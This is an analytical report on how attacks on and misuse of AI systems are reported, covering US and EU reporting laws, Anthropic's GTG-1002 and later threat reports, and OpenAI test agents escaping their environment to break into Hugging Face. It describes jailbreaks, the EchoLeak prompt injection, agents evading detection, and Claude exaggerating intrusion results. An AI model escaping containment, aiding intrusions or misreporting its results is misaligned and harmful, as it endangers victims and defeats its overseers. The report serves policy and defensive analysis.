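CISA has also replaced the forum in which officials and infrastructure companies discuss security. The old forum, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, dated from 2006, and Andersen said its charter had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity. The new forum is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported its creation on 2 July. Its four types of council let companies and agencies assess new threats, exchange good practice and advise DHS. It will run for two years unless the homeland security secretary extends it.

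Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act gives the secretary power over it and also lets the secretary exempt advisory committees from the federal law on open meetings. The exemption matters because a company is unlikely to describe its weaknesses in a public meeting.

ANCHOR-CI is for planning; a company that has just discovered an attack on its AI assistant would not wait for a council to meet. Andersen said before the launch that the new framework would let CISA convene working groups on particular subjects, such as industrial control systems and undersea cables. CISA could easily add a group on attacks against AI, which could decide what the AI-ISAC is supposed to do.

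### The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409

The government moved much faster on a related problem. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, whose participation is voluntary. The White House launched it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, six weeks after the order and 12 days past the deadline.

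The order's clearinghouse is meant to cope with the many bugs that AI systems are finding in ordinary software. It coordinates scanning for "software vulnerabilities", finds and validates them, and helps to prioritise repairs and distribute patches. Although its name suggests a place to report attacks on AI, section 2(d) does not mention jailbreaks, poisoned training data or any other attack on a model.

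The launch confirmed this reading. A White House official told Hadas Gold that the aim was to avoid wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities" (*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). The Linux kernel's maintainers had been complaining about this kind of duplication. Reuters reported that developers of open-source AI models were taking part (*US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*), while the White House described its partners to Gold as makers of open-source software. Either way, the partners are looking for bugs in software.

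Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them, removes duplicates, and passes them to vendors through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's platform for coordinated disclosure. An ordinary bug in an AI product, such as a flaw in the program that loads a model, could presumably be reported through the same channel, since it is a software vulnerability. A prompt injection might qualify if the vendor treats it as a vulnerability, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but a jailbreak almost certainly would not.

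After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to take part in this clearinghouse. That promise therefore mainly concerns the bugs its models find in other people's products. The promise relevant to attacks on Claude is a separate one, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

The order also sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials could well find jailbreaks during that time. The order instructs them to share assessments of what a model can do in a cyberattack with developers, "as appropriate", but it contains no instruction to warn other developers about a weakness in a model's safeguards.

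Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act. In July, several industry associations told House leaders that the administration had made this clear, and that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally at risk" if the Act expired.

### When the law requires a report

So far, all of this sharing and reporting is voluntary. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November 2026 a White House task force discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents, and how to get infrastructure companies to reveal attacks without fear of legal consequences. By then, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their agents breaking out of test environments, often weeks or months after the incidents.

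The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for writing it. In February 2026, Andersen hoped to have news within weeks, but according to Bureaucracy Times the rule has been under White House review since 1 October.

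The European Union and California have made some reporting mandatory. The EU's AI Act puts reporting duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply and gives specific deadlines. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products in general, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

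| Law or code | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Is a successful but harmless attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
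| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | Only if it is a serious breach, such as the theft of a model's weights |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A malicious attacker exploits a vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report, and a final report later | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, if the attacker was malicious |
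| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Generally no |

The AI Act will separately require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market regulators once the rules for those systems apply. Providers will normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 if somebody has died and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

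SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft or alteration of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The only trigger that requires no harm covers the model's own behaviour rather than an outsider's attack, and it applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

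These laws require little when nobody has been hurt. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 alarmed the US government enough to take the model off the market, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would have required a report, because the jailbreak caused no death, damage or disruption. The Cyber Resilience Act would not have applied either, because Amazon was testing the model and had no malicious purpose. Anthropic's promise to tell the government about significant jailbreaks goes well beyond its legal duties.

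The same is true of the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025. California must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a jailbreak that has only produced dangerous text, and has not led to an injury, isn't one. The channel therefore doesn't cover such a jailbreak, even if the developer doesn't answer a report of it.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring reports of harmless attacks, because its reporting duty depends on what the attacker did, not on how much damage resulted. If criminals had used EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, and the Act had applied to the product at the time, Microsoft would have had to send a warning within a day of learning about the attack, even if the criminals had read only one trivial email. Since nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak, no report would have been due.

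But the Act covers products, including the online services that a manufacturer provides to make them work. It probably covers an AI assistant built into an installed office program, but not a chatbot that exists only as a website. Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability in the Act's sense is also debatable, for much the same reason as under US law.

Early reporting creates a security risk when repairs are slow. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, but the first warning is due whether or not a fix exists. Some repairs will take as long as EchoLeak's did, so European authorities will sometimes know for months about a weakness that criminals are using and nobody can yet fix. Anyone who stole the authorities' records would have a list of attacks that still work. The Act lets the authorities delay passing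 on a report on security grounds, which reduces the number of copies, but the original would still be just as useful to a thief.

Requiring reports of every harmless jailbreak would make this worse and overwhelm officials with minor cases. It seems reasonable to require developers to report only universal jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects, and to a single authority. Each report would describe the jailbreak's effects and how often it works, but leave out the prompt to avoid creating another collection of working attacks. The government would then learn how well the safeguards are working before anyone is hurt, when the information is most useful.

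## Company threat reports and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Incident reports required by European and Californian law go to officials. The public learns about the misuse of AI models mainly from threat reports, in which a developer describes attackers it has caught and chooses what to include.

Anthropic's best-known threat report, published on 13 November 2025, describes an espionage campaign by a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, using the abbreviation for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it catches abusing AI. The claim that Claude had done 80–90% of the work made headlines. Many security practitioners were less impressed because the report contained no indicators of compromise and very little that anyone outside Anthropic could check.

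The attackers in this campaign used Claude as a tool to attack ordinary computer networks, so the evidence was split. Anthropic had the conversations in which the group directed Claude, and the victims had any traces the intruders left on their systems.

### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, and coordinated with authorities. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate", which leaves open whether it notified all of them. Anthropic also told industry partners, but it does not name them or the authorities. Its only explanation of how it caught the group is that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

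The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" and named no victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, apparently a misreading of the number targeted.

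Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report gives no evidence for this. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some evidence. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more that he could not reveal. Working hours are weak evidence, since an attacker can imitate them. Shared infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders have not seen it.

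Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model when they could build their own. She wondered whether they had wanted to be noticed. That is speculation, and the hackers may simply have wanted the best tool available, but it is a fair reason to want to see the evidence.

Anthropic based its 80–90% figure on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. The figure's exact meaning is unclear. Anthropic applies it to "tactical operations" in one place, but elsewhere puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort". It also gives times for two stages of the campaign. Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes in one stage, compared with two to six hours and five to 20 minutes in the other. The operator's share of the time in these stages was therefore between about 1% and 14%,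 so either Anthropic measured something other than time or other stages needed more human work.

The figure also seems to leave out preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought that once they had it, they could do work that would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered other experts' doubts. The claim may well be right about the hours when the attacks were running, but it would be wrong to conclude that anyone could now run such a campaign by pressing a button.

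Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. This is a problem for investigators as well as the attackers, because a log in which Claude says it stole a database does not prove that it did. Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions, but it would probably have needed the victims' help.

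### The practitioners' complaints

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report had no indicators and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

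Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign at all. But she said defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were. She wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure.

Suppose a chemical manufacturer that Anthropic never contacted reads the report and wonders whether the same group attacked it. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it would not know if the group had attacked this manufacturer by hand or with another company's model. A list of the group's network addresses would let the manufacturer search its September records, but without one it can only look for the general signs of a break-in that it should already have been checking for.

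Anthropic agrees with Beaumont that the group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security tools. Fingerprints of those tools would have added little as indicators, because defenders can already recognise them and legitimate testers use them too. Addresses and account names would have been more useful, at least for searching old records, even if the group had abandoned them by November.

The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had shared no indicators, code or network data, yet had given capable hackers a blueprint for copying the campaign. The blueprint complaint is somewhat overstated, because the basic idea was already public. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had used a version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. But Anthropic did describe the campaign stage by stage, including which decisions the operators kept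 for themselves. Such an account can help attackers as well as defenders, while a list of an attacker's network addresses helps almost nobody but defenders, so publishing only the account is hard to defend as a way of limiting misuse.

### Reasons for withholding the details

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop, adding that the company had not wanted to share them with the general public. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic kept everything to itself, but doesn't explain why the public should not have the indicators. Private sharing also helps the chemical manufacturer only if one of those partners passes on a warning.

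There are better arguments for silence than the one Klein gave. A victim that a developer notifies privately will usually expect not to be named, and may refuse to help an investigation that could end in publicity. The conversation logs are even more sensitive than the names, because they may contain the victims' passwords, maps of their networks and records about their customers. Publishing them would expose the victims a second time. These are strong reasons to withhold names and raw logs, but much weaker reasons to withhold the attackers' addresses.

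An investigation may also still be under way. The group knew in September that Anthropic had caught it, because its accounts stopped working, but it may not have known which of its servers investigators had found. Publishing a list of those servers would have revealed this. But this concern fades with time, and Anthropic could release the list a few months later for companies that want to search their old records.

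Finally, outsiders could not check the 80–90% claim because much of the evidence for it is in logs that only Anthropic holds. An independent reviewer could still read the logs in confidence and publish a judgement on whether the figure is fair, without revealing any victim's data. The reviewer would be most useful on the questions Easterly asked, such as how often people had to intervene.

CNAS cites the campaign in its case for more sharing between AI companies and the government. The US law that protects such sharing was lapsed for most of the time between Anthropic's investigation and its report, but nothing in the company's account suggests that the lapse caused any delay.

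### Later detail on GTG-1002

MITRE has since added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue. The entry breaks the campaign into 26 techniques, such as creating a hidden account to keep access. Companies can compare these with what their own alarms would catch. The entry describes the group as "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. All 26 techniques cite the same source, so the entry adds no further evidence about the campaign.

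Anthropic gave more detail on GTG-1002 in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking over the previous year. They wrote that GTG-1002 had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets. The previous November, Anthropic had mentioned only technology companies and government agencies as examples of confirmed successes.

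They also gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although its range of techniques was not extraordinary. It used 30, compared with 16 for the median account, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more. In their view, the group stood out because it had an AI agent link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no number for that, so a defender who receives only a list of techniques misses the feature that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

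The score adds up ratings for the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Outsiders can't recalculate it because it draws partly on Anthropic's internal intelligence. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Figures like these can help a security team decide what to prepare for, but not find out whether GTG-1002 has been in its network.

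### Reports that others can act on

By September 2026 Anthropic had changed its practice. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a section of indicators for several of the hacking cases. For criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, the company lists network addresses, Telegram groups and places where the criminals sent stolen data. According to an Associated Press story on WDBO's website, the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, which Easterly had asked for ten months earlier.

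The most useful case in it concerns a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic names the group's malware, provides indicators, and describes what the group did in enough detail for particular businesses to check their systems. For example, the group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and changed their settings to send guests' traffic to its own servers. Any such company can check its settings for changes like these. The group also registered its own devices on victims' email systems, so administrators can look for unfamiliar devices.

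This case is also easier to check than GTG-1002 because readers can compare reports from two companies, which probably saw different parts of the operation. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi method, which it calls CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

The indicators may not stay useful for long, however. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until it went undetected. A file fingerprint could have been useless by the time Anthropic published it. The advice to check Wi-Fi settings and registered devices should stay useful for longer.

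Other cases in the same report contain less information that defenders can use. Anthropic reveals a surprising amount about GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, but gives no indicators. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group had also used Claude to find more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment in a single month. Anthropic sensibly doesn't name the products, since some of the vulnerabilities may still be unpatched, but it should have said whether it told the manufacturers. It says only in general terms that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

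The section on copying models names the alleged culprits and gives large numbers, but readers can't check these claims. Anthropic says it observed more than 151 million exchanges attributable to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so independent confirmation would be especially valuable. It also says that the Chinese developer Zhipu targeted another American company's best model and used Claude to grade the answers. Anthropic therefore had evidence of an attack on a competitor. If that competitor is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, this is the kind of evidence the forum's agreement is meant to cover.

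OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish reports on attackers. Google released a threat tracker on model copying earlier in 2026. A company's other products partly determine what it can usefully report. Microsoft runs email services and makes the software on many victims' computers, so it can often examine the malware itself. A company that only provides a model sees the attacker's requests and may never learn what happened on the victim's computer. Defenders needed information from both kinds of company in the SesameOp case of 2025, because Microsoft had the malware but OpenAI was better placed to see who was controlling it through OpenAI's API.

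### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was by AI agents rather than on a model, but it split the evidence in much the same way. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. It had more than 17,000 recorded events and could explain how the attacker got in, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and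 the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The Record noted that this first statement omitted which software was vulnerable and what data the agents had reached. OpenAI named the software a week later. By then Hugging Face had published a technical timeline, dated 27 July, which the security company Elastic matched stage by stage to rules for detecting similar attacks. OpenAI's full account followed on 26 August, along with an independent assessment by the research groups METR and Redwood Research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The victim's records were enough to warn other defenders, but establishing whose agents they were required OpenAI's records, and METR and Redwood could study the agents' behaviour only because OpenAI cooperated.
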